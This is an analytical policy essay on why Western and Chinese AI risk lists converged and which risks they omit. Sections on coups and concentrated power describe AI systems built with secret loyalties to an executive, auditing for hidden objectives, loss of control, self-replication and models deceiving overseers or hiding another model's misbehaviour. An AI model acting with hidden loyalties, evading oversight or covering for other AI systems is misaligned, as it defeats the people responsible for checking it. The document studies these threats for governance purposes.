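European and American lawmakers produced similar lists of AI dangers because they copied earlier texts, took advice from some of the same experts and heard from the same few companies. China's drafters borrowed too, but most of their list comes from domestic concerns.

### What each explanation predicts

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the spread of free markets and democracy, describe four ways a policy can diffuse between countries:

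- Coercion: a powerful country pressures or pays a weaker one to adopt it.
- Competition: a country follows its rivals for fear of losing investment or exports.
- Learning: evidence from abroad changes officials' minds about what works.
- Emulation, or imitation: a country adopts the policy because governments it admires, or experts it trusts, treat it as the right thing to do.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes learning from imitation by whether the follower pays attention to an action and its results or to who took it. A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone get burned has learned about burners, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did is imitating his brother. Shipan and Volden studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of all four mechanisms,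 though the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others.

Experts can also carry a policy across borders. Haas (1992) calls a group that does this an "epistemic community". Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical policy aim. Officials turn to such groups when they don't know what to think about a technical problem. Most governments were in that position on AI in 2023.

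Each government may instead have chosen its list independently. Simmons and colleagues treat this as the null hypothesis for any claim of diffusion. A shock that hits many countries at once, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, could produce similar policies even if no government looked abroad. Gilardi (2016) also distinguishes convergence, which is an outcome, from diffusion, which is a process. Showing that one list influenced another therefore requires evidence of how they were made, not just similarities between them.

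| Explanation | What it should leave behind |
|---|---|
| Independent response to the same models | Similar dangers in different words, soon after evidence for each appears |
| Learning | Adoption after another government's list has shown results |
| Imitation | Copied wording, including parts that don't fit the new setting |
| Competition | Similar rules in places that want the same companies |
| Coercion | Demands from a stronger government, then compliance by a weaker one |
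| Expert community | The same people, with the same beliefs, behind several texts |

More than one of these can be true of the same text, because an expert who works on two documents may well copy from the first into the second.

### Copying, competition and pressure

The AI Act omits the same comma as the G7 code, which is very strong evidence of copying. The American states copied even more openly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York's drafters later copied even the bill's boast about leading the world in AI.

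Learning from a policy's results explains very little of the list's spread. Governor Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, before California's SB 53 had taken effect, so she had no results to learn from. Legislators could still learn what was politically possible. Shipan and Volden count lasting political support as one sign of success that other governments can observe, and by December California's governor had at least signed SB 53 after vetoing its predecessor.

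New York also had a practical motive for copying, so "imitation" doesn't fully describe what it did. Shipan and Volden expect governments to adopt a neighbour's policy when uniformity brings benefits, as it does with infrastructure. A shared definition lets a company run one compliance programme for several states, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises clients to do so.

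The more familiar kind of competition, loosening rules to attract business, should be weak here. According to Crowell & Moring, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to comply with California's law, so California has less reason to fear that adopting a law will drive companies away.

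The federal government pushed against adoption. President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. New York's governor signed her state's act that same month, and Illinois followed in July. The threat may have encouraged states to keep their laws modest, but it can't explain why they passed them. Within California, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city such as San Francisco can't use such rules to cover risks the state left out.

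### References to other countries' standards

Some of the borrowing has a legal basis in Article 56 and Recital 116 of the European Union's AI Act, which set out a duty to take international approaches into account. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites Article 56 and names industry best practice as another influence.

But this duty is weak, since the drafters still removed discrimination from their compulsory risks even though the G7 code lists it. The duty better explains why they looked abroad than what they chose.

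The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also hoped that other countries would borrow from it, and their statement on the chapter called it a possible "starting point for global standards". A recital adds that companies may be able to rely on international standards where those cover the same subjects. If a standards body adopted the four risks, a company could then meet a European commitment by following a standard written elsewhere but based partly on the chapter.

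SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A company could answer that it tests its models as the EU code recommends. This could make testing methods more similar in the two jurisdictions, but it wouldn't add manipulation to California's list, because the statute defines catastrophic risk separately from the framework requirement.

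The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" also refers companies back to their own work. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a best practice. Developers have since rewritten those frameworks to satisfy the law.

### The people who worked on several texts

Yoshua Bengio is the most visible link between the documents. He co-wrote the 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities, chairs the International AI Safety Report and vocally supported California's SB 1047. Shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, Bengio began chairing the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation, according to CSIS. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, was also vice-chair of the EU code's transparency group.

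To show that such people mattered, Haas requires a researcher to identify the members, establish their beliefs, trace their actions, show which plausible outcomes they ruled out and consider other explanations. Membership is easy to document here, but shared belief is harder to establish. Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the California Report, publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 while Bengio was campaigning for it. The two agreed more about which dangers deserved study than about what the law should do. The group looks like a loose network whose members disagree about policy, which falls short of Haas's definition.

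The lists Bengio was involved with also differ. The January 2025 edition of his international report has thirteen categories, and SB 1047 left out manipulation, which the EU code made compulsory. His involvement helps explain how knowledge of one text reached the people writing the next, but not why particular dangers stayed on the list. Bommasani's role in the EU code is even weaker evidence, because his group worked on transparency and the four risks are in the safety chapter.

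Campaign groups may have mattered more, at least in the states. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) names Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help write it. Encode Justice had also sponsored SB 1047. CSIS reports that many organisations took part in both the EU code and the state bills, that some shared philanthropic funders, and that leading state legislators coordinated their efforts.

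Haas also recommends comparing periods when a group of experts had access to government with periods when it didn't. President Biden's 2023 order included the evasion of human control in its definition of a dangerous model, but President Trump's 2026 order leaves it out. The change is equally consistent with safety researchers losing influence in Washington and with a new president having different priorities.

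### The same companies everywhere

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have commented on nearly all the rules. Their influence is easier to see in the duties the rules impose than in the list of risks. CSIS found no shutdown requirement like SB 1047's in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and it links the change to pressure from interested parties, including AI companies.

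Anthropic went furthest in proposing text to legislators. In July 2025 it published a transparency framework that it said governments could apply "at the federal, state, or international level". Large developers would have to publish how they assess and reduce CBRN risks and harm from models that act on their own against their developers' intentions. The framework did not require them to cover cyber attacks.

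California didn't get its list from Anthropic's proposal, because SB 53 already had its main categories of risk in March 2025, four months before Anthropic published the proposal. The proposal could have influenced the bill's later turn towards transparency, but the governor's working group had already recommended transparency in June.

Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly committee. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Legislators narrowed the definitions to meet opponents' concerns, so the opponents probably had more effect on California's final list than Anthropic did, the only frontier developer the committee names as a supporter.

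OpenAI has mainly wanted uniform rules across jurisdictions. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let companies follow the European list instead of a Californian one. Legislators accepted only federal substitutes for the incident-reporting rules.

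By 2026 OpenAI was promoting what it calls "reverse federalism". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes this as states passing matching laws that together work as a national standard. MultiState adds that "a key voice in the debate", probably OpenAI, suddenly changed its mind and backed the Illinois bill. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI called the Illinois measure one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country, even though it requires the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. If OpenAI accepted an unwelcome audit to keep the definitions the same, it presumably values uniformity highly. That preference helps explain why Illinois kept California's list, but not how the list came to contain these dangers.

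### Government testing bodies

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its safeguards and its capabilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. They did not test persuasion, although researchers at the British institute were studying it and led a persuasion experiment with 76,977 participants.

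The weapons, cyber and control items were in government texts before either institute had tested anything, so the list can't have originated with the institutes. Their work does make the list harder to change. Once two governments have hired biologists and security specialists and built tests for those dangers, officials have results for them and much less evidence about others.

Wider international cooperation seems to have spread ways of testing more than a shared view of what is dangerous. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first joint exercise covered general knowledge, performance in several languages and made-up answers, none of which is on the standard list. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the institutes as working on common practices while the EU experts were drafting the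 code, so the two groups could have influenced each other.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has outlasted the policy that created it. In 2026 it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### China's contacts

Chinese officials and researchers have had contact with Western lists despite the political rivalry. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and has had a nominee on every advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. It doesn't belong to the international network of institutes, but it set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but published no shared list.

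The most relevant contact was an unofficial one in Beijing in March 2024, organized by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists. Bengio and other Western researchers met Chinese participants including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance. Their joint statement proposed five red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its overseers.

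Six months later, TC260's first framework warned that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and seek power. The resemblance and timing suggest a link, but researchers everywhere used these ideas by then, and a few common phrases are much weaker evidence than a copied sentence. The weapons entry does contain a copied sentence, which points to President Biden's order as the source. The order was available online, so copying from it did not require a meeting.

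The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from a conference in April 2025, came too late to affect TC260's first framework. Chinese and American scientists contributed to it, and it builds on the International AI Safety Report. It could have influenced the second version of TC260's framework or the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which both appeared later that year. However, it concerns how to build, assess and control AI systems safely, and gives little guidance on which dangers a government should regulate.

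These contacts explain the Shanghai framework much better than the national one. The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote for an audience that includes foreign developers, and they adopted a similar format of thresholds and red lines. TC260's long list includes entries on ideological security, supply-chain disruption and foreign export controls, which reflect the concerns of the Party and the state and could not have come from a Western list. Chinese drafters most likely started from a domestic list and added the imported items.

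### Shared development or separate responses

CSIS concludes that the frameworks evolved together between autumn 2023 and 2025, through overlapping groups of companies, academics and campaigners. It doubts that there was a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for EU rules spreading because companies apply them worldwide and other governments then follow. It considers Executive Order 14110 the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, and says the AI Act's negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a benchmark.

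Manipulation is a useful test of this because the EU code is the only one of the nine frameworks CSIS compared that includes it, so it should appear wherever European influence reached. The documents Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators include it, but none of the three state laws do. The EU has therefore changed what some companies write down, wherever their models are sold, but not what American legislators consider catastrophic. CSIS is right about the laws but slightly underestimates the EU's effect on companies.

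Most of the borrowing went one way, from the White House to the G7 and the AI Act, and from SB 1047 to SB 53, New York and Illinois. "Evolved together" therefore also suggests more mutual influence than the texts show. The main exceptions are the company frameworks, which influenced the laws and then changed to fit them.

Another explanation is that governments saw the same models and drew the same conclusions. This fits cyber attacks in 2026 best. The Trump administration had opposed most AI safety rules, but after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, it briefly considered government review of models before release. In June it chose a voluntary process, and the same month it blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Officials were reacting to a model's cyber abilities, and their definition of a covered model depends only on those abilities,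 so responding to evidence can evidently produce a much shorter list than the standard one.

Governments put these dangers on their lists in 2023 by borrowing, since the first lists came before most of the evidence. They might have reached the same forecasts separately, but they probably wouldn't have chosen the same phrases. Evidence better explains why the items stayed, because later test results made two of them, biological weapons and cyber attacks, harder to remove.

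### Who set the agenda

Some critics think that a small, well-funded group chose the dangers on the list. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows, through another organisation, to work on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network steered Washington towards speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms. Open Philanthropy has also funded GovAI and CSET, two of the research centres that write most about these rules. CSIS adds that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process.

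The usual reply is that funding gets advice heard but doesn't make it wrong, and that elected politicians still had to agree. They often didn't. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and legislators cut SB 53 well below what its sponsors wanted. Labour unions and civil society groups also supported SB 53. Concern about uncontrollable AI also appears in China, where these donors have far less access, but this is a partial reply at best because Chinese drafters had American texts to consult.

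Other critics blame the companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had supported exempting small developers from SB 53. The statute's main duties do apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The large companies also disagreed with one another over SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously favoured its final version.

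Companies could influence the list without lobbying, as long as regulators started with the tests the companies were already running. This form of the complaint is harder to answer, because the EU code's chairs defended their shorter list partly by pointing to companies' existing safety frameworks, whose categories the companies had chosen themselves.

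## Risks missing from the list and the case for adding them

Some risks may be missing only because a few officials and researchers left them out in 2023 and later drafters copied their list. But the risks that remained on the list through three years of copying have enough in common to show roughly which conditions get a risk included. Some of the missing risks meet those conditions about as well as loss of control does.

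### What gets a danger onto the list

Most of the risks on the list are there because they meet four conditions: the harm is severe and arrives quickly, the most capable models make it much more likely or much worse, a developer can test for the risk before release, and the developer can act on a bad result, for example by adding safeguards or holding the model back.

OpenAI's five criteria for choosing its risk categories, which include severity and measurability, are the closest thing to a written rule for what belongs on the list. The criteria don't cover who could act on a test result, but under the laws and codes it is mainly developers, who carry nearly all the duties.

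| Risk | Severe and fast | Depends on frontier models | Testable before release | Developer can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | yes | yes | partly, through tests of knowledge and laboratory help | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | yes | doubtful, since materials are the main obstacle | hardly, without classified information | yes |
| Cyber offence | fast, though deaths are less certain | yes | yes | yes, until it publishes the weights |
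| Loss of control | possibly | yes | some warning signs | yes, if it notices in time |
| Harmful manipulation | usually slow | probably | yes, for short conversations | partly |

Only biological and chemical weapons and cyber offence meet the criteria for inclusion fairly easily. When OpenAI applied its own criteria, it put nuclear and radiological weapons among its "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet track. Loss of control is on the list because the stakes are high, even though the tests for it are poor. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's view that the scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and OpenAI calls its tiers for this risk exploratory, except for self-improvement.

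*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by Governor Newsom's working group, notes that thresholds for deciding which developers a law covers "necessarily center what can be measured". The point also applies to lists of risks, but drafters have made an exception for loss of control, which they include even though nobody can test for it. The lack of a test is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to leave out another risk.

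### Coups and concentrated power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI good enough to replace these people would remove that check. They describe three routes:

- Singular loyalty: a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him.
- Secret loyalty: a company's chief executive has its AI systems build the next generation with a hidden allegiance to him. That generation builds the next, until some of its descendants are running military robots.
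- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials have models far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

The size of the AI workforce matters as well as its loyalty. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10^23 operations per second available by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million copies (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13). A plotter with that much help would need very few human accomplices. He might not need an army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

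An AI-enabled coup is severe and can be fast. It depends on frontier models almost by definition, because the plotters' advantage comes from having a model that others lack. Developers could also test for some of the risk by having one team try to insert a secret loyalty into a model while auditors try to find it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, in which auditors with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

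The developer's own leaders may be the threat. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the models companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased system. Testing a model before release does not protect against people who never intend to release it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend measures inside the company, such as dividing model development between teams, logging internal use and securing systems even against senior executives. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

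Sceptics can reply that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who says it is must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available checks fail. Davidson and colleagues do this fairly well for coups. It is harder to do for commercial dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, describes a company making a temporary lead permanent by filing huge numbers of patents and shaping regulation. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* limits the term to "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people", which would probably exclude a coup in one medium-sized country.

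A category limited to coups could also miss leaders who extend their own powers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), citing political science research, says democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups. Many of the steps may be legal. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that help with a power grab can look just like help with lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only across many sessions.

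They also say that all three routes need AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when they wrote. Models have improved a good deal since then, especially at hacking, but they are still far from able to replace an army. They argue for starting early because the abilities could arrive faster than anyone can write good rules.

The EU code lists "concentration of power" among the examples that companies must draw on when they search for further risks. The American state laws don't mention it. Their definition of catastrophic risk would probably miss a coup in which a person directs the AI systems, because it covers murder and cyberattacks by a model only when nobody is supervising the model. It also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, and a president attempting a coup would describe his orders as lawful. A rule about who inside a company may use an unreleased model,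 and who checks what they do with it, would help more than adding a tier for "coup capability".

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose power without anyone plotting to take it or an AI going rogue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP is paid to workers. Companies therefore have to please customers and attract workers.

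If AI does the work more cheaply than people, less money reaches households, and the economy depends less on what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grew rich through automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes each further change harder to resist. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say in how society is run. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

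This scenario is awkward for the standard list because it could happen even if every model passed every existing test. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it. For example, a well-behaved model can replace a company's staff exactly as the company intended.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks a smooth loss of human power is unlikely because people also organise, countries take different paths, and trends reverse. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that competitive pressure would defeat it. But they offer little evidence that it would, and Jedlička is right to treat the outcome as much more open than they do. He still predicts serious social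 conflict, perhaps set off by the mere expectation of very advanced AI.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a developer's safety framework is the wrong place for this risk. No test before release can show that a model will change a country's tax base, and their own argument implies that a developer that held back would lose out to one that didn't. Statistics offices are better placed, since they could track the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of government revenue that still comes from people's work. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for ways to estimate how disempowered people have become.

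None of the main instruments names the risk. The International AI Safety Report comes closest in its section on human autonomy, and the EU's phrase "risks to society as a whole" could in principle include it.

### Automated AI research

This would be the easiest category to add. Half of the twelve company frameworks already include it, and Anthropic has asked legislators to add it too. OpenAI separated it from other kinds of autonomy because it saw a distinct danger that AI capabilities would accelerate in a way that is hard to track.

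OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate research. One sign would be improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 taking a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 (about four weeks in OpenAI's example), sustained for several months. OpenAI says that if a model reached "Critical", it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

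Four weeks (20 business days) is also the time the EU code gives as suitable for most evaluations. If a company produced a new generation every four weeks, its testers would be finishing their tests of one model as the next arrived. The best reason to monitor this risk separately is that managing every other risk on the list depends on people having time to test and respond.

The EU drafters probably dropped their separate entry because a capability is not in itself a risk. Faster research does not in itself kill anyone, and it may help some people live longer. However, the drafters kept cyber offence, which is also close to being a capability.

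A practical worry is that developers want to automate research. They can act on a warning, but the result that triggers it is also good news for their business. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes thresholds that outsiders could use to compare companies, and it treats automated research separately from misuse. That separation makes sense because a misuse scenario can be built around an attacker and a victim, which faster research doesn't have.

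### Critical infrastructure and nuclear command

Most risks on the list involve an attacker or a model that escapes control. An AI system could also make a serious mistake while doing a legitimate job in critical infrastructure. Suppose several electricity companies use the same model to balance supply during a heatwave, and an update makes it misread one type of sensor. The companies all cut power to the wrong districts on the same afternoon, and 300 people die.

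The developer would have two days to report the disruption under the EU code. It should also have considered the danger beforehand, because the code includes critical infrastructure among its examples, though not among its compulsory risks. California's definition would probably not cover the disruption, however many people died, because the model didn't help anyone build a weapon, attack a computer or evade anyone's control, and misreading a sensor wouldn't count as murder.

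When a single electricity company relies on the model, this is a job for the company and its regulator, who know the grid and chose to rely on the model. The case for leaving it to them is weaker when hospitals, railways and power stations all depend on one model, because each regulator sees only its own industry. The developer may be the only organisation that knows who all the customers are. The G7 code and Recital 110 both mention chain reactions that could affect an entire city, but the four compulsory risks include nothing comparable.

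Nuclear command is a more extreme case. An AI system that summarises radar data could confidently report a nonexistent attack to a leader who has only a few minutes to decide how to respond. Few dangers are as severe or develop as quickly. But governments decide whether to connect such systems, and the laws on frontier models mostly don't cover those decisions. The state definitions exempt lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

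Governments would therefore have to bind themselves, by treaty or domestic law, but developers still decide what they sell and on what terms. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) identified the industry's turn towards military work as an emerging source of harm. None of the four headings would lead a company to assess a defence contract.

### Agents that interact

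*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the dangers from groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. As *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines these terms, agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together, conflict when their interests differ and they can't reach an outcome they all accept, and collude when they cooperate in a way that harms everyone else.

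AI agents could cause harm together even if each one had passed every test its developer gave it. Suppose a factory fire makes an antibiotic scarce, and twelve hospital groups use AI agents to buy medicines. The agents might all switch to the same substitute and buy up the supply within an hour, or bid against one another until the smaller hospitals get nothing. The suppliers' agents might settle on a high price without anyone telling them to.

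The case for listing risks from interactions between AI systems is that testing models one at a time won't reveal how they behave together. The EU code requires companies to consider models' tendencies to collude or coordinate poorly, and it lists interaction with other AI systems as another source of risk. TC260's version 3.0 has a section on agents.

But interaction is a way for harm to happen, not a type of harm, and a developer sees only its own side of an exchange with a competitor's agent. The evidence is also early. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that contact between agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not make them less safe. Moltbook is only one setting, and a fairly harmless one compared with a market or a power grid.

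Changing how companies test for the existing categories would add more than creating a new one. For example, a cyber evaluation could include ten agents that can communicate with one another, and a test for loss of control could check whether one model will hide another's misbehavior.

### Discrimination, psychological harm and job loss

Slow harms can be very large and still fail the American definition. The next table uses invented numbers to show why.

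| Harm | Scale | Why it isn't a catastrophic risk in California |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app with 30 million users contributes to serious self-harm in 1 user in 100,000 each year | 300 people a year, six times the threshold | 300 separate incidents, and none of the listed conduct |
| A hiring model wrongly rejects 2% of 5 million applicants | 100,000 people | No injury and no damage to property |
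| A million workers lose jobs that paid $40,000 a year | $40 billion a year, forty times the threshold | No single incident, and lost wages are probably not property damage |

The single-incident condition excludes these harms however serious they are. The EU code has no such condition, and its examples include risks to non-discrimination, public mental health and economic security. A company can still leave these risks out if weaker models would do the same damage. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says risks to fundamental rights may be more likely to affect people now than the extreme risks, but covering them would make providers' costs harder to predict.

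Those who defend the omission say other laws suit these harms better. Discrimination law, for example, already holds employers responsible for whom they reject, whatever software they use. Consumer or product law can cover harm to users, and governments deal with unemployment through taxes, benefits and job training, none of which a model developer controls. This argument is close to decisive for job loss. It is also a good argument about discrimination, but an incomplete one, because an employer can't inspect how a developer trained the model.

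The division of labour fails when only developers have the necessary information. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored each for detail on seven social-impact topics, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a full account). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy its training used or how it treated the people who labelled the data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned those workers. A law could require companies to publish such facts without classifying low pay or energy use as catastrophic risks.

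### Whether the short list steers attention

Supporters of a short list say that it concentrates scarce expertise and that people can agree on it. The record supports the second claim, since three states have enacted a short list, while the longest lists are in Recital 110 and TC260's frameworks, neither of which creates duties. But those lists may be long partly because they create no duties, since drafters can include more risks when listing one has no consequences.

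Critics say that a short list draws money and attention away from everything else. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct count of tests by category. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies in the EU code, and found good agreement with human experts on a sample. They then used their own judgement to assign the capabilities and tendencies to the four specified risks.

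| EU risk | Questions assigned | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88% is misleading. Prandi and colleagues counted false answers and bias as part of manipulation, and those two account for about 161,000 of the questions behind that figure. Only about 0.3% of all the questions test whether a model can manipulate anyone. The table does show that these benchmarks have far more questions on bias, which the EU drafters removed from their compulsory list, than on weapons, hacking and escape combined.

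That is a weak answer to the critics. Five of the six benchmarks are older than the first government lists, so the lists could not have shaped them. Companies also run many of their weapons and cyber tests privately, so this method can't count them. And the number of questions is a poor measure of effort, because a multiple-choice item about stereotypes takes almost no work to run, while a study of whether novices can follow a laboratory procedure takes months.

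Changes over time are more useful. In the reports that Reuel and colleagues scored, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, with a significant drop after the third quarter of 2023. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, then recovered to 1.09 a year later. Some of these quarters include only four models, so the averages are noisy.

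The timing fits the critics' account, because the first government lists appeared in the second half of 2023. But the developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons. One said their company played down bias because of the "current political climate". Another said companies didn't report on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. The study also left out evaluations of subjects such as biosecurity, so it can't show that effort moved to those subjects.

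One interview supports a weaker version of the complaint. A developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, developers will often test for a risk the law omits only when doing so helps the business. Tools are also starting to be built around the law's categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public dashboard that scores models on 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks, grouped under the EU's four risks. A buyer who relied on it would learn little about a danger that fits none of the four.

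*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers evidence in favour of a limited list. Its own list of risks largely follows company policies, the state laws and the EU code. The paper checks this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and finds that it covers all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. This check is useful, but an incident database can't reveal harm that builds up without a distinct incident, and the paper says its list was not designed for structural risks.

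The claim that short lists hide cumulative harm is correct for the American laws, because their wording excludes such harm. The claim that short lists take effort away from other subjects is plausible but unproven. Someone could test it by comparing the staff time or computing power that each developer spent on each category before and after 2023, but only developers have those figures.

### Ways to revise a list

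The simplest remedy is to add a category. This would work well for automated research, because several companies already have tests and thresholds for it. Gradual disempowerment is a poor fit, since developers would have to write a section about something they can neither measure nor change. Each addition also gives opponents something new to object to, and California's bill became narrower under that kind of pressure.

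The EU's open-ended search avoids this, but it leaves the first judgement to companies, and Stelling and colleagues found that most made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks. The code contains a partial remedy. According to the European Commission, companies must consider relevant information from the AI Office and from other bodies that the Office endorses for this purpose. The AI Office could therefore tell every signatory to consider collusion between agents next year without amending the list of four. It could also publish the risks that companies considered and dropped, without naming the companies.

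Legislators could instead define risks by their outcomes rather than by how they come about. If California deleted its three kinds of conduct and kept the thresholds, its definition would cover the power cut that killed 300 people and attacks that criminals supervise. It would still exclude slow harms unless the state also replaced the single-incident requirement with a yearly total. Developers could then fairly complain that they couldn't tell in advance what to test.

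*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how an outcome could become something testable, at least for cyber and biological misuse. Its authors divide each risk into scenarios, estimate the harm without AI, and then estimate what AI adds. Indicators such as benchmark scores feed into that second estimate. In simplified form:

added harm = (probability with AI × damage with AI) − (probability without AI × damage without AI)

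Suppose a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year without AI and a 1.2% chance with a certain model available. The model adds 20 expected deaths a year. If the true chance with the model is 1.02%, it adds two. Nobody can estimate such chances to within 0.02 percentage points, so counting expected deaths is better for comparing models under the same assumptions than for deciding whether one is safe. It would also let regulators compare a rare disaster with a frequent smaller harm, which current lists make difficult.

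A developer can also cover more risks without adding categories to its list by counting smaller harms within the existing ones. Google DeepMind (2025, updated April 2026) did this with "tracked capability levels" in some of its existing domains.

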